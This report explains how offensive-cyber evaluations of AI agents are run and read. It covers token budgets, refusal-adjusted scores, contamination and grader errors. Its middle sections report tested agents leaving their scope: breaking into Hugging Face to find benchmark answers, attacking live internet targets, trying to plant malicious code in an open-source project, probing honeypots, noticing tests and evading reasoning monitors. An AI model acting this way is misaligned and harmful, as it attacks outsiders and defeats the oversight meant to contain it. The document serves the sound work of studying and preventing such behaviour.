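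To tell whether a new model finds more flaws because it is better or because it searched more, testers would have to give the old and new models the same version of the software, the same tools and the same budget. Both models would have to search before anyone fixed the flaws, or the second would be left with only those the first had missed. Maintainers would judge the reports without knowing which model had produced them. Testers would also have to repeat the comparison at several budgets. Suppose the new model finds 20 real flaws for $10,000 and the old one finds 10. If the old model also reaches 20 with $30,000, the new one has made the same search cheaper. If the old model levels off at 12 however much the testers spend, the new one can find flaws that the old one cannot.

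No published comparison meets all these conditions. Anthropic has a private test in which models search a fixed set of open-source programs for flaws and try to exploit them. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview caused a crash in 76.7% of cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 61.5%, which suggests a real but moderate improvement at finding flaws. Epoch AI cautiously concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws, but that its clearest advantages over earlier models were in raising fewer false alarms and in judging which flaws were serious. That conclusion still seems right, and both advantages save maintainers time.

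Irregular's results allow a firmer judgement about OpenAI's models because they include costs. GPT-5.5 had already found the most severe flaws that Sol found, and Sol's cost per success was similar or slightly higher, so Sol showed little sign of progress over GPT-5.5. Astra found zero-days that Sol had missed, and its cost per success across Irregular's three test suites was about a third of Sol's, assuming the same price per token, so more spending can't explain the improvement. But Astra is also better at writing exploits, and some of its extra successes may have come from flaws that Sol could find but not exploit.

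## Choosing the agent, the budget and the number of attempts

GPT-5.5's two published ExploitGym scores, 13.4% and 26%, came from different set-ups. Any such score measures a model together with its scaffold, tools, budget and other test conditions.

Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance out of it. Attackers do this too, and they can keep improving their tools long after the test is over. Suppose testers have an agent attack the dental clinics' booking page and stop it after $2 of tokens. If the agent needed $10 to find a way in, they would record a failure, even though anyone willing to spend $10 could break in.

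### The version of the model

A model's name doesn't identify it precisely, because developers save many versions, called checkpoints, during training and may send testers more than one. After testing two checkpoints of Mythos Preview, AISI concluded that notable jumps in capability do not always require a new release.

Developers also update models after release. OpenAI notes in the system card for GPT-6 Astra that its figures for earlier models may come from newer versions than the ones it tested at launch. Sol's score in Astra's card can therefore differ from the score in Sol's own card, even if the test hasn't changed.

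### Testing without refusals

Developers need to know what a model could do if its safeguards failed, because that determines how strong the safeguards must be. If they tested with the safeguards on, a well-protected model would look incapable, and they might conclude that it didn't need the protection.

Testers can switch off the filters around a model, but the model will still refuse some requests because it was trained to. Developers therefore also train a version that does not refuse, called a helpful-only model. The different training may also affect its skill. In an OpenAI biology test about predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, the standard version of Astra scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version 0.35. In a test about viruses entering cells, the standard version scored 0.42 and the helpful-only version 0.45. It is safest to test both versions and use the higher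 score, as OpenAI did in its table for the protein test.

Testers without a helpful-only version can adjust the score instead. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra's knowledge of biology, left out the questions that the model refused:

refusal-adjusted score = correct answers / (all questions − refused questions)

If a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and refuses 30, its raw score is 40% and its adjusted score is 40/70, or 57%. The adjustment assumes that the model would have done equally well on the questions it refused. It might have got all or none of them right, so its score without refusals could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. The assumption is doubtful for dangerous tasks, because the ones a model refuses may also be the hardest.

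Readers need to know how a developer adjusted a score for refusals. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 48.44% on a test of biology troubleshooting, or 63.46% after adjustment. These scores imply that Astra refused about 24% of the questions if OpenAI excluded refusals, or about 15% if it counted them as correct answers.

SRE-Bench offers a rough check on the method for cyber tasks. Astra scored 57% in the public set-up, with missing results (mostly refusals) counted as failures. Excluding them raises the score to 82.3%, much closer to the 88.0% it scored with safeguards off, although the scaffold and budget also differed.

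Adjusting for refusals is harder when an agent never openly refuses. It may stop trying halfway through an attack, or describe a solution without attempting it, as some models did in Meta's tests of Code World Model. A grader would count these as ordinary failures unless someone read the records.

### Tools, advice and internet access

*Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks* compares ten models from seven developers on all 200 challenges of NYU CTF Bench. It uses a factorial design, which varies several parts of the set-up in combination to separate their effects. The solve rate rose by 9.5 percentage points when the agents were moved from Ubuntu, an ordinary version of Linux, to a Kali Linux environment with more than 100 security tools preinstalled. The best model, Claude 4.5 Opus, solved 59% of the challenges, and the runner-up,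 Gemini 3 Pro, solved 52%. The effect of the environment was larger than this 7-point gap, so a test that gave the better tools only to Gemini could easily have ranked it first.

Advice was much less useful, and automatically written prompts and tips for each category of challenge often lowered scores in the well-equipped environment, possibly because a tip that suits most challenges in a category misleads the agent on the others. The scaffold divides the work between a planner, which decides what to try, and executors, which carry it out. Using different models for these roles brought no meaningful benefit.

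Older models seem to have needed more support. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) reports that removing the planner from an earlier version of this scaffold cut the solve rate from 19.0% to 14.0%. In another early scaffold, EnIGMA, worked examples in the prompt added 6.2 points. Testers therefore can't assume that the scaffold that worked best for last year's model will also work best for this year's.

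Unlike general advice, hints about the target save the agent part of the search. On AgentCyberRange, the most detailed hints raised GPT-5.5's success rate by about 15 percentage points. Such hints are reasonable if the test simulates an attacker with inside knowledge, or if testers want to show that a model fails even with help, but the resulting score doesn't show what an outsider could do.

Internet access can make a test either more or less realistic. In AgentCyberRange, Liu and colleagues let agents install extra tools during a run, as any attacker could. The version of ExploitGym that OpenAI used for Astra blocks this and keeps the agent offline, partly to make cheating harder. An offline agent may fail because it lacks a tool or a manual. An online agent may find the published answer, though this is less of a problem in a search for zero-days, which have none.

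### What a larger token budget buys

Stopping an agent early used to make little difference to evaluation results. Many models lost track of their work or couldn't recover from a mistake, so extra tokens mostly added cost. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular, reports that this changed with models released around November 2025, which could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual token budget. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

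The effect is larger in long attacks. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that performance on AISI's first two ranges rose in proportion to the logarithm of the token budget. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. For Claude Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones, ten times the tokens added roughly six steps, or slightly less than two for each doubling. Further gains soon become expensive, but the person paying for the tokens needs no skill to get them.

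Later results show that some models do level off. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, all ten models examined on AISI's CTFs were still improving at 50 million tokens, but on The Last Ones only three of five were still improving at 100 million. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had stopped improving, apparently because the remaining steps were too hard for it, and the later checkpoint of Mythos Preview had levelled off near the maximum score.

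A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, from millions for an hour's work to billions for a week's. No model completed the whole attack in The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so if AISI had set a limit of 10 million, it would have reported that no model could do so.

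Large budgets are affordable for single tasks. At AISI's 50-million-token limit, a run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. AISI's CTF data covers 71 tasks, so five attempts at each would cost around $3,550 per model at that average. Irregular's runs of up to 1,000 turns cost from under $1 for easy challenges to nearly $100 for a few hard ones.

To choose a budget, Irregular proposes looking at the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Suppose 20 attempts with a low limit cost $40 and succeed once, so the cost per success is $40. With a higher limit, they cost $120 and succeed eight times, or $15 per success. With a still higher limit, they cost $300 and succeed ten times, or $30 per success. AISI suggests using the budget with the lowest cost per success, which is the middle one here. That is a good estimate of what an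 attacker with many possible targets would spend. But an attacker who wants one particular target may gladly pay for the highest limit, because it produces two more successes.

Testers also set the reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers or acts. More reasoning can improve each decision, but it leaves fewer tokens for further actions. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench even at the lowest effort OpenAI tested, so that benchmark can't measure any gain from more effort.

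### One long attempt or several short ones

Testers can use a token budget for one long attempt or divide it among several short ones. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* compares the two on TerminalBench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. With a total of 10 million tokens, the models solved an average of 65.7% of the tasks in one attempt and 72.0% in ten attempts of a million tokens each. With a total below about 5 million, one long attempt was better because the short ones ended too soon. For Opus 4.6, one attempt was better even at 10 million.

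The comparison did not include cyber tasks, but dividing the budget among several attempts would clearly be a mistake on The Last Ones. If ten attempts share 100 million tokens, each gets 10 million, which is a third of the fewest tokens any model has needed to finish.

Repeated attempts help more when each one gets the full budget. On SRE-Bench, they raised Sol's score from 55.9% on a single attempt to 68.7% within four. Readers need to know both the number of attempts and the budget for each, because "four attempts" may mean four times the tokens or the same total split four ways.

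The agent may also learn whether an attempt worked. AISI told its agents when they had completed a cyber task. This is realistic for a break-in, because an attacker can see whether a password works, but an analyst trying to understand an unfamiliar program often has no such confirmation.

### Limits on tokens, money and time

A token limit stays the same when prices fall or computers get faster, so it is the best choice for repeating a test later. But testers don't all count the same tokens. AISI counts everything the model reads and writes, while OpenAI plots its ExploitGym results against output tokens only. The difference is very large for agents, because the model rereads the record of its work at every turn. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 tokens per turn and receives 1,000 in reply. After n turns it has written 1,000 × n tokens, but it has read and written 1,000 × n² in total. After 50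 turns, that is 50,000 tokens written and 2.5 million in total.

A spending limit is closer to an attacker's situation. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) allows $3 per attempt and counts any attempt that costs more as a failure. That buys 600,000 tokens from a model priced at $5 per million, but 6 million tokens from one priced at 50 cents per million. This is a fair test of what $3 can do but a misleading way to find the more capable model, and the result will change whenever a developer changes its prices.

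Time matters when defenders might notice an attack or install a fix. But results under a time limit also depend on how busy the developer's servers are and how fast the model runs. For example, Opus 4.6's many timeouts on SEC-bench Pro are weak evidence of what it could have done in a whole day.

### Why AISI also keeps a low limit

AISI keeps the 2.5-million-token limit and simple scaffold of its trend series so that it can compare new and old models under the same conditions. The limit is also meant to make the tasks hard enough for AISI to estimate the task length, in human working time, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. It can't make this estimate if the model almost never fails. Even with the limit, GPT-5.5 succeeded in every attempt at five of the six longest tasks, and without the limit it did so on all six.

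The low limit can greatly understate a model's ability. One recent model reached 80% success on tasks of about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens, and on tasks of about four hours with 50 million. AISI also found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at the higher limit. Keeping the low limit holds conditions constant across models, but it understates ability by a growing amount.

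Testers can measure success within 2.5 million tokens and within 50 million tokens from one set of runs. They let each agent use up to 50 million tokens and record how many it has used when it succeeds. This works only if the agent doesn't know its limit, since it might work differently if it knew it had more tokens.

### When a score is a lower bound

Developers often call their scores lower bounds, because a better scaffold or a larger budget might have raised them. The clearest evidence for this is a score that was still rising when the tokens ran out. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* measures the rise at the limit as

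growth = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀(2)

Growth is measured in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and anything below 1 counts as levelling off. If a model scores 57% with 25 million tokens and 60% with 50 million, its growth is 3/log₁₀(2), or about 10 points, so 60% is very probably a lower bound on what it can score. A flat curve doesn't establish the model's maximum score, because the model might still score higher with a different scaffold.

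An inflated score is not a lower bound on a model's ability. OpenAI suspects that Astra remembered some of ExploitBench's flaws, so its 100% score is not a reliable lower bound on how well it exploits unfamiliar ones. Success on a network without defenders is also not a lower bound on success against a defended one. Luck can also push a score above a model's true success rate, especially if testers try several scaffolds and publish only the best result.

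Even a justified lower bound can't show that a model is safe, since that requires an estimate of the most it could do. Reflection, an American developer, tested its open-weight model Beam on 50 of Irregular's private challenges, with a limit of 1,000 commands and a scaffold (also called a harness) not tuned for security work. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) calls the score "a property of the harness as much as of the model" and accepts that a stronger harness could raise it materially. The report still rates the cyber risk as limited, partly because Beam did much worse on hard challenges than on medium ones.

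That is a reasonable argument, but a plot of success against budget would have strengthened it. Beam also solved only 9 of the 14 easy challenges, while most models in the comparison solved nearly all of them. Reflection had trained Beam to refuse harmful cyber requests. If the tested version kept that training, some of the five failures may have been refusals.

### What a published result should state

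AISI asks evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, so that readers can tell whether a poor result comes from a weak model or a restrictive test. Readers also need to know the other choices, such as the agent and the number of attempts. The table applies this fuller list to two tests in OpenAI's system card for Astra.

| What readers need to know | ExploitGym | Attack on the browser |
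|---|---|---|
| Model version, and whether it could refuse | GPT-6 Astra; refusals not mentioned | GPT-6 Astra; refusals not mentioned |
| Scaffold and tools | Scaffold not named in the text | Codex with up to 64 subagents; common research tools |
| Reasoning effort | Not given in the text | Ultra |
| Budget | Limit on tokens, size not given in the text; no time limit | No limit given; took 29 hours, then 12 more |
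| Number of attempts | Not given in the text | Not given |
| Starting information | Source code, compiled program, description of the flaw, input that triggers it | Goal, source code and working copies; no expert hints |
| Internet access | None | Web access |

OpenAI plots the ExploitGym result against output tokens, so readers can see how it changes with the budget. But OpenAI doesn't report the scaffold or the number of attempts, so another laboratory couldn't repeat the test. The description of the browser attack is fuller, but readers still can't tell whether Astra succeeded on its only attempt or on one of many.

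Neither description makes clear whether Astra could refuse, although OpenAI gives separate helpful-only results for several biology tests. This omission matters little for Astra, because refusals would only have lowered scores that were already high enough to support a Critical rating. It would be serious if a developer wanted to show that a model was below a threshold.

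## Keeping the tested agent within its limits

Testers get the best performance out of an agent by removing its refusals, giving it hacking tools and letting it work for many hours. These choices also make the test hazardous. An agent that fails to break into a copy of the dental clinics' booking page might then attack the company that makes the picture-reading program, or the computer where the testers keep the answer. Either attack could lead to the flag, but both are outside the scope of the test (the systems and actions the testers have authorised). In July 2026, agents in several cyber evaluations attacked real organisations.

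### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July it disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. It didn't know which model was behind the agent, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were behind it. OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, the benchmark of known flaws, on models with reduced refusals and without the filters that protect its products. An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release was responsible for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for some of it.

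The test environment had no direct internet access, but the agents reached the internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they took control of parts of the systems that run Hugging Face's public service and downloaded four private code repositories. They were looking for the answers to ExploitGym's tasks.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that the company had warnings well before the break-in. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about activity inside the research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken over an internal service, so they shut it down. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, one day before the agents reached the internet. The alarm that led OpenAI to Hugging Face came on 19 July, and staff made the connection the next day.

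In its first announcement, OpenAI credited its own security team with discovering the activity. That is accurate for the alarm on 19 July, but Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion and made it public by then. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites Reuters' sources, who said OpenAI noticed only after the FBI had heard of the breach. OpenAI's later timeline is compatible with this.

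Impossible tasks were a major cause. No model has solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents in separate runs discussed with one another. Agents were also more likely to join these discussions when they had larger reasoning budgets. The large budgets that reveal a model's full ability therefore also give it more time to look for a way round the task. Training had made the problem worse by sometimes rewarding agents for getting results by probing systems outside their task.

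OpenAI stopped the evaluation, shut down the research model and paused some of its frontier training for two weeks. It then put separate network barriers around each agent's sandbox and the wider group of machines. Automated monitors now read the agents' reasoning and actions and alert staff who can stop a run. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI says these monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. But it expanded them with this incident in mind, so the claim is weak evidence that they would catch a different kind of attack.

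### AISI's test on the live internet

AISI's incident began on 25 July, during a comparison of two cyber ranges that used seven models and 122 runs. AISI had deliberately left internet access on so that agents could download tools, which meant they didn't have to break out of anything to get online. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it says the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow.

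By these figures, Mythos 5 went out of scope in 9 of its 43 runs and Sol in 1 of its 35. The difference is hard to interpret because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online, and agents in later runs found and used them.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers and ended all the runs within an hour. The team found them through general security monitoring, because AISI had no monitor on the evaluation itself. The agents had been taking unsanctioned actions since 25 July.

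According to OpenAI (2026), the prompt named the networks that the agents could attack and several systems that they couldn't, but it didn't explain how they could use the internet. In some runs, a set-up mistake also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the rules. These problems only partly explain why agents went out of scope, because agents also did so in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

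AISI now requires a reason for each grant of internet access. It also decided to add monitoring that can block actions during a run, and to check that the intended route to the goal works. In October, AISI published an update on its security changes and the remaining work.

Other incidents that summer came from a simpler error. Irregular told models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real website, and an OpenAI model broke into that site, believing it was part of the exercise. Anthropic found four incidents in which a similar error at one evaluation partner had put Claude on the open internet. It then had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts of earlier runs for other incidents and found none as serious. A model with a stronger tendency to respect limits might still make this mistake, because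 it would have no reason to think the target was real.

### Measuring whether a model stays in scope

These incidents gave evaluators a reason to measure how often a model leaves its scope. In a typical test, they give the agent a hard task, place a tempting target outside its scope and count the runs in which it tries to attack that target. Because the test measures propensity, failed attacks also count as violations.

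After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built such a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks. It hid a second flag in the surrounding infrastructure as a honeypot, which took about as much effort to reach as solving an easier ExploitGym task. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attacked the honeypots in 56% of tests (55.4% in the later system card). GPT-6 Astra never did, and it solved 1.3% of the assigned tasks legitimately.

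Even if 300 independent runs contain no violation, the true rate could be as high as 1%, because a 1% rate would produce 300 clean runs about one time in 20. At that rate, a single attempt at each of ExploitGym's 898 tasks would lead to about nine violations. OpenAI warns that the test covers only two planted services in unusually difficult challenges.

The system card describes several other scope tests, including one by AISI:

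| Tester | What counts as a violation | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Attacking a honeypot during a very hard task | 55.4% | 0% |
| OpenAI | Trying to get round a safety reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| OpenAI | Working round a warning or an access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| OpenAI | Following improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| AISI | Attacking outside targets when the task does not address internet access | – | 60 of 499 (12%) |
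| AISI | The same, when the task forbids internet access | – | 2 of 500 (0.4%) |

The 19% for warnings comes mainly from low-stakes office tasks, but it shows that Astra's zeros don't extend to every kind of restriction.

An agent's set-up can affect its behavior as much as the underlying model does. OpenAI found that running the agent with the scaffold and standing instructions of its Codex product could reduce the tendency to attack surrounding infrastructure more than a hundredfold, which would cut a rate of 56% to less than 0.6%. But standing instructions that discourage harmful actions might also make the agent less willing to attack its assigned target, so testers who want to measure capability can't simply adopt them.

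Developers of security products now also aim to keep agents in scope. OpenAI's November 2026 announcement, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, presents a model trained both to find exploitable flaws and to keep to the limits that researchers set. A company that uses such an agent to test its own network needs it to keep to those limits, because an agent that enters a supplier's network is attacking someone who never agreed to the test.

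### Why OpenAI and AISI reached different results

AISI's study, summarised in OpenAI's system card, simulated a difficult cyber evaluation in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other language models produced the responses to the agent's commands, so the agent could not reach any real system. In the 60 violations, Astra attacked simulated outside targets. In some cases it tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, much as Mythos 5 had done on the real internet.

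The two organisations even disagree about whether Astra is an improvement. It did better than Sol in all four of OpenAI's tests in the table, but AISI found that it carried out simulated supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

An explicit ban on internet access cut AISI's violation rate from 12% to 0.4%, so the wording of the task clearly matters. The 0.4% rate is easily compatible with OpenAI finding no violations, because 300 runs at that rate would contain none about 30% of the time. But wording can't explain the gap between OpenAI's result and AISI's 12%, because OpenAI presents the honeypots as a test of an implicit restriction, one a model should respect without being told, and AISI's first version also left the restriction implicit. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap either, since at a true rate of 12%, even 50 runs would have only about one chance in 600 of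 containing no violation.

The environments probably explain part of the difference. OpenAI planted two targets inside the test's own infrastructure, whereas AISI simulated a whole internet, where many more things could go wrong. OpenAI's training also penalises cheating and unauthorised actions. Stealing a flag from the test infrastructure is an obvious form of cheating, but the training may not have carried over to how Astra treats an outside software project.

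A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Astra often considered in its reasoning that AISI's environment might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If it attacks only targets that it correctly judges to be fake, the 12% figure greatly overstates the danger to real ones. AISI is cautious about this explanation because, in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they acted. A model can also look safer than it is if it leaves a honeypot alone because it suspects a trap. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, found that Astra expressed awareness of being tested in about half of its samples at the highest reasoning setting, and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in Apollo's own tests were not substantial evidence either way.

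Neither figure is a reliable estimate of how often Astra would attack a real outsider. The higher one is the safer assumption when planning a test, because an unnecessary barrier does much less harm than an attack on an outsider's systems.

### What containment costs in realism

The simplest precaution is to keep the agent offline, but testers then have to guess which tools and manuals it will need, and a wrong guess lowers the score. They can instead provide a local store of approved software. OpenAI's test had such a service, and the agents got out through it, so any shared service needs as much protection as the sandbox. Testers should also try to reach the internet from inside the sandbox before each run. This check would probably have revealed Irregular's misconfiguration.

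A second, independent barrier limits the damage if an agent breaks through the first. Isolation barely reduces realism when the target is a single program, because testers can run a copy inside the sandbox. A company network is harder to isolate, since real ones depend on cloud services, email and software updates that testers must imitate or leave out. Some internet domain names are permanently reserved for testing. Using one for a fictional company ensures that it doesn't share its name with a real website, but an agent may recognise the name and conclude that the company is fictional.

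Clear instructions are the easiest protection to add. They take away almost no realism if the test concerns only the simulated network, but AISI's two remaining violations show that they can't replace a barrier. In AISI's study, Astra often asked for permission (81%), but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). The automatic reply in an unattended run should therefore refuse any request to go outside the scope. Testers can also remove tasks that nobody can solve, except in a test with no planted route, such as Zero Energy. There, they could let the agent end the run by submitting a well-supported report that it found no route.

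A monitor for a hacking test has to detect when the agent turns to the wrong target, since hacking itself is the task. Monitors that read the agent's reasoning can catch a plan early, but OpenAI found that a model may write down less of its reasoning when it has information about the monitor. Astra could also sometimes evade such monitors when testers told it to. Testers should therefore also watch network traffic, which doesn't depend on what the agent writes.

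Someone must also have the authority and the duty to stop a run. OpenAI's staff traced the alarm of 27 June to the right evaluation and still let it continue. A rule that staff stop a run whenever they can't rule out a violation would prevent this, but it would also cause some false alarms. In a run as long as GPT-6 Astra's on Zero Energy, a mistaken stop near the end would waste almost two days of work. Mistaken stops could also bias the score, because the most inventive runs may look the most suspicious. Testers can reduce both problems by pausing runs so that they can resume them later, and by reporting any run they end early separately from failed runs.

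## Checking whether a score can be trusted

An agent's score can be misleading even when the agent stays within its limits and captures the flag. Suppose an agent breaks into the copy of the dental clinics' booking page within minutes. It may be very good at finding flaws, it may have read about this one during training, or it may have used a password that the testers left on the machine by mistake. The score is the same in each case, so testers can't rely on it alone.

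### Remembered answers

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes a test's answers or closely related material. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original ExploitBench but 39.0% on the 20 newer flaws that OpenAI collected, which is one reason to suspect contamination.

Better evidence comes from the run in which Astra failed with its assigned flaw but succeeded with another that it recalled. OpenAI identifies the recalled flaw as CVE-2024-0517, which has a later catalogue number than the assigned flaw, CVE-2023-6702. An old version of a program also contains any flaws that people found later, so a model that remembers those disclosures has several flaws it could exploit.

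Attackers can use this kind of memory too. The clinics installed their picture-reading program years ago, so a model that remembers published flaws in old software might break in without discovering a new one. The 100% score may therefore be a fair guide to the danger for organisations that don't install fixes, but it is a poor guide to how well Astra would exploit a flaw disclosed last week.

The drop from 100% to 39.0% is not all due to memory. To score 100% on the original set, Astra needed only one success in five attempts at each flaw. The newer score appears to be an average over single attempts, since 39.0% of 20 flaws is 7.8, not a whole number. If Astra had a 39% chance of success on every attempt at every flaw, it would succeed at least once in five attempts about 92% of the time (1 − 0.61^5). Real successes cluster on the easier flaws, so the true figure would be lower, but the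 change in scoring method could explain much of the drop. The newer tasks may also be harder, or in some cases impossible.

Comparing Astra with a second model, Sol, helps to separate these explanations. OpenAI reports that Sol scored 78.5% on the original set and, when it ran into fewer limits, 11.5% on the newer one. If Astra led only because it remembered more, its lead should have shrunk on flaws that neither model could remember, but it was 21.5 points on the original set and 27.5 on the newer one. The increase itself means little, because Astra couldn't score above 100% on the original set and Sol got credit there for unfinished exploits. But since the lead didn't shrink, better memory is unlikely to be the main reason for it. Astra also used two zero-days during the newer test, and it can't have remembered those because nobody had published them.

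The comparison can't show how much both models benefited from memory. To measure that, testers would need a model trained on neither set. The drop in its score between the sets would show how much harder the newer tasks are, and a larger drop in Astra's score would suggest that memory had raised its score on the original tasks. But a model trained before 2023, when some of the original flaws were still unpublished, would be too weak to exploit a browser engine.

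Testers can look for contamination in the records of an agent's work, where the agent may mention a catalogue number or a function that nobody gave it. The main remedy is to use new material, but the flaws from June to August 2026 are now public, and later models may train on them. Testers then have to collect another set and run the older models on it too. Private programs such as those in SRE-Bench stay useful for longer, which is why OpenAI used SRE-Bench as its second check. Astra led Sol on that benchmark by 32 points on single attempts.

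### Saturated tests and impossible tasks

OpenAI used its CTF suite and CVE-Bench to judge whether a model reached its High level, but has since retired them as saturated. A saturated test can still identify a weak model, but it no longer distinguishes between strong ones.

A test can saturate well below 100%. Epoch AI explains that faults such as incorrect problem statements can make the last few points impossible to earn, or a matter of luck. One sign of saturation is that models score close together on one test but far apart on others. In June 2026, GPT-5.5-Cyber led GPT-5.5 by only 3.8 points on CyberGym, but Neowin reports scores of 39.5% and 25.95% on ExploitGym, a gap of almost 14 points.

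Saturation can also mislead people about how two companies' models compare. Some commentators argued in spring 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was hardly better than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI found that many of the benchmarks these commentators relied on were almost saturated, and that others had been run on the earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview. ExploitBench and ExploitGym later showed a large gap in exploit development.

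Impossible tasks create a false ceiling, which readers can correct for if they know roughly how many tasks are solvable:

rescaled score = raw score / share of tasks that are solvable

Epoch AI sets the highest achievable score on CyberGym at 95% to allow for the benchmark's vague descriptions. For ExploitGym, it uses 65%, the middle of the makers' estimated range. That ceiling equals 584 of the original 898 tasks, so Mythos Preview's 157 successes give a score of 27% instead of 17.5%.

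The ExploitGym ceiling may be too low. If only 198 tasks remain unsolved, at least one model has solved each of the other 700, or 78%. Some of those solutions may have used a flaw other than the assigned one, so they don't prove that the makers' estimate is wrong. The table shows how much the choice of ceiling matters, assuming the same ceilings apply to the 869-task version OpenAI used for Astra and Sol.

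| Model | Raw score | With a 65% ceiling | With a 78% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% | 65% | 54% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% | 47% | 39% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 17.5% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.4% | 21% | 17% |

Rescaling keeps the models in the same order and preserves the ratio between their scores (Astra's is 1.4 times Sol's in every column), but it changes how much room for improvement remains. A reader who sees 42.4% might conclude that Astra fails on most exploitable flaws, when it probably succeeds on more than half.

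Benchmark makers can avoid the problem by choosing tasks they know are solvable. ExploitBench uses only flaws that are known, or strongly suspected, to allow code execution, while ExploitGym doesn't filter its flaws this way. But filtering leaves flaws that are easier to exploit than a typical one, so the score is less informative about an attacker who has to work with whatever flaw is available.

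### Errors in the grading

OpenAI found that SEC-bench Pro's public grader couldn't reliably trace a crash to the right source files, and that these errors limited how high published scores could go. OpenAI had used this grader for Sol's system card.

For Astra's card, OpenAI added a second agent that reviews the record of the attempt and checks whether repairing the intended files makes the input harmless. This test is more direct because an input that still works after the repair must depend on something else. OpenAI also reported the improvement to the benchmark's maintainer.

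Scores from before and after the repair are not comparable. GPT-5.5-Cyber's 69.8% in June probably came from the public grader, so the new grading may account for some of the difference between it and Astra's 85.4%. After publishing Sol's card, OpenAI also updated its scoring and infrastructure for ExploitBench, which raised scores slightly. Comparisons between models are therefore more reliable when both scores come from the same document.

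A grader can reject valid solutions or accept invalid ones, and the effect depends on how strong the model is:

measured score = true score × (1 − share of valid solutions rejected) + (1 − true score) × share of invalid solutions accepted

Suppose a grader rejects 10% of valid solutions and accepts 5% of invalid ones. A model that truly solves 80% of the tasks will score 73%, while one that solves 2% will score almost 7%. Wrong rejections matter most for strong models, and wrong acceptances, which matter most for weak ones, could make a harmless model appear to be developing a dangerous skill.

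Experts can mark a random sample of accepted and rejected attempts by hand to estimate how often a grader wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects an attempt. Checking only accepted attempts would have missed valid solutions that SEC-bench Pro's grader rejected.

### Success by an unintended route

A test can also fail to measure the intended skill even when the grader correctly determines that the agent reached the goal. ExploitGym therefore uses a judge that gives no credit for break-ins through the wrong flaw. According to Wang and colleagues, the judge also rejects attempts that reproduce a known public exploit.

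CyberGym may make good models look worse than they are because it counts only crashes caused by the flaw described in the task. Epoch AI notes that, according to Anthropic, frontier models cause a crash in more than 95% of cases if any flaw counts. Epoch AI also thinks the instructions don't make it very clear that the agent must use the flaw described. Many failures under this rule may therefore come from agents that found a real flaw and had no clear sign that it was the wrong one. Clearer instructions would fix this with less work than a better grader.

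A test's set-up sometimes leaks the answer. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model had to pick out which of five candidate proteins bind to a target. OpenAI didn't tell it that only one was correct, but some interim versions of the model worked this out because the name of a setting on the test machine included "single_true". OpenAI found the leak by reading the records and has retired the test, partly for this reason. A cyber test can leak in the same way if a file name or a comment reveals the type of flaw.

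The meaning of an unintended success depends on whether an attacker could use the same route. An attacker could use a second flaw in real software, but not a leaked answer. The router mistake on Zero Energy is harder to classify, because real companies also misconfigure routers, but not necessarily in a way that removes the first stage of an attack. If testers publish the number of successes by each route, readers can choose the count that fits their question.

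### How much ten runs can show

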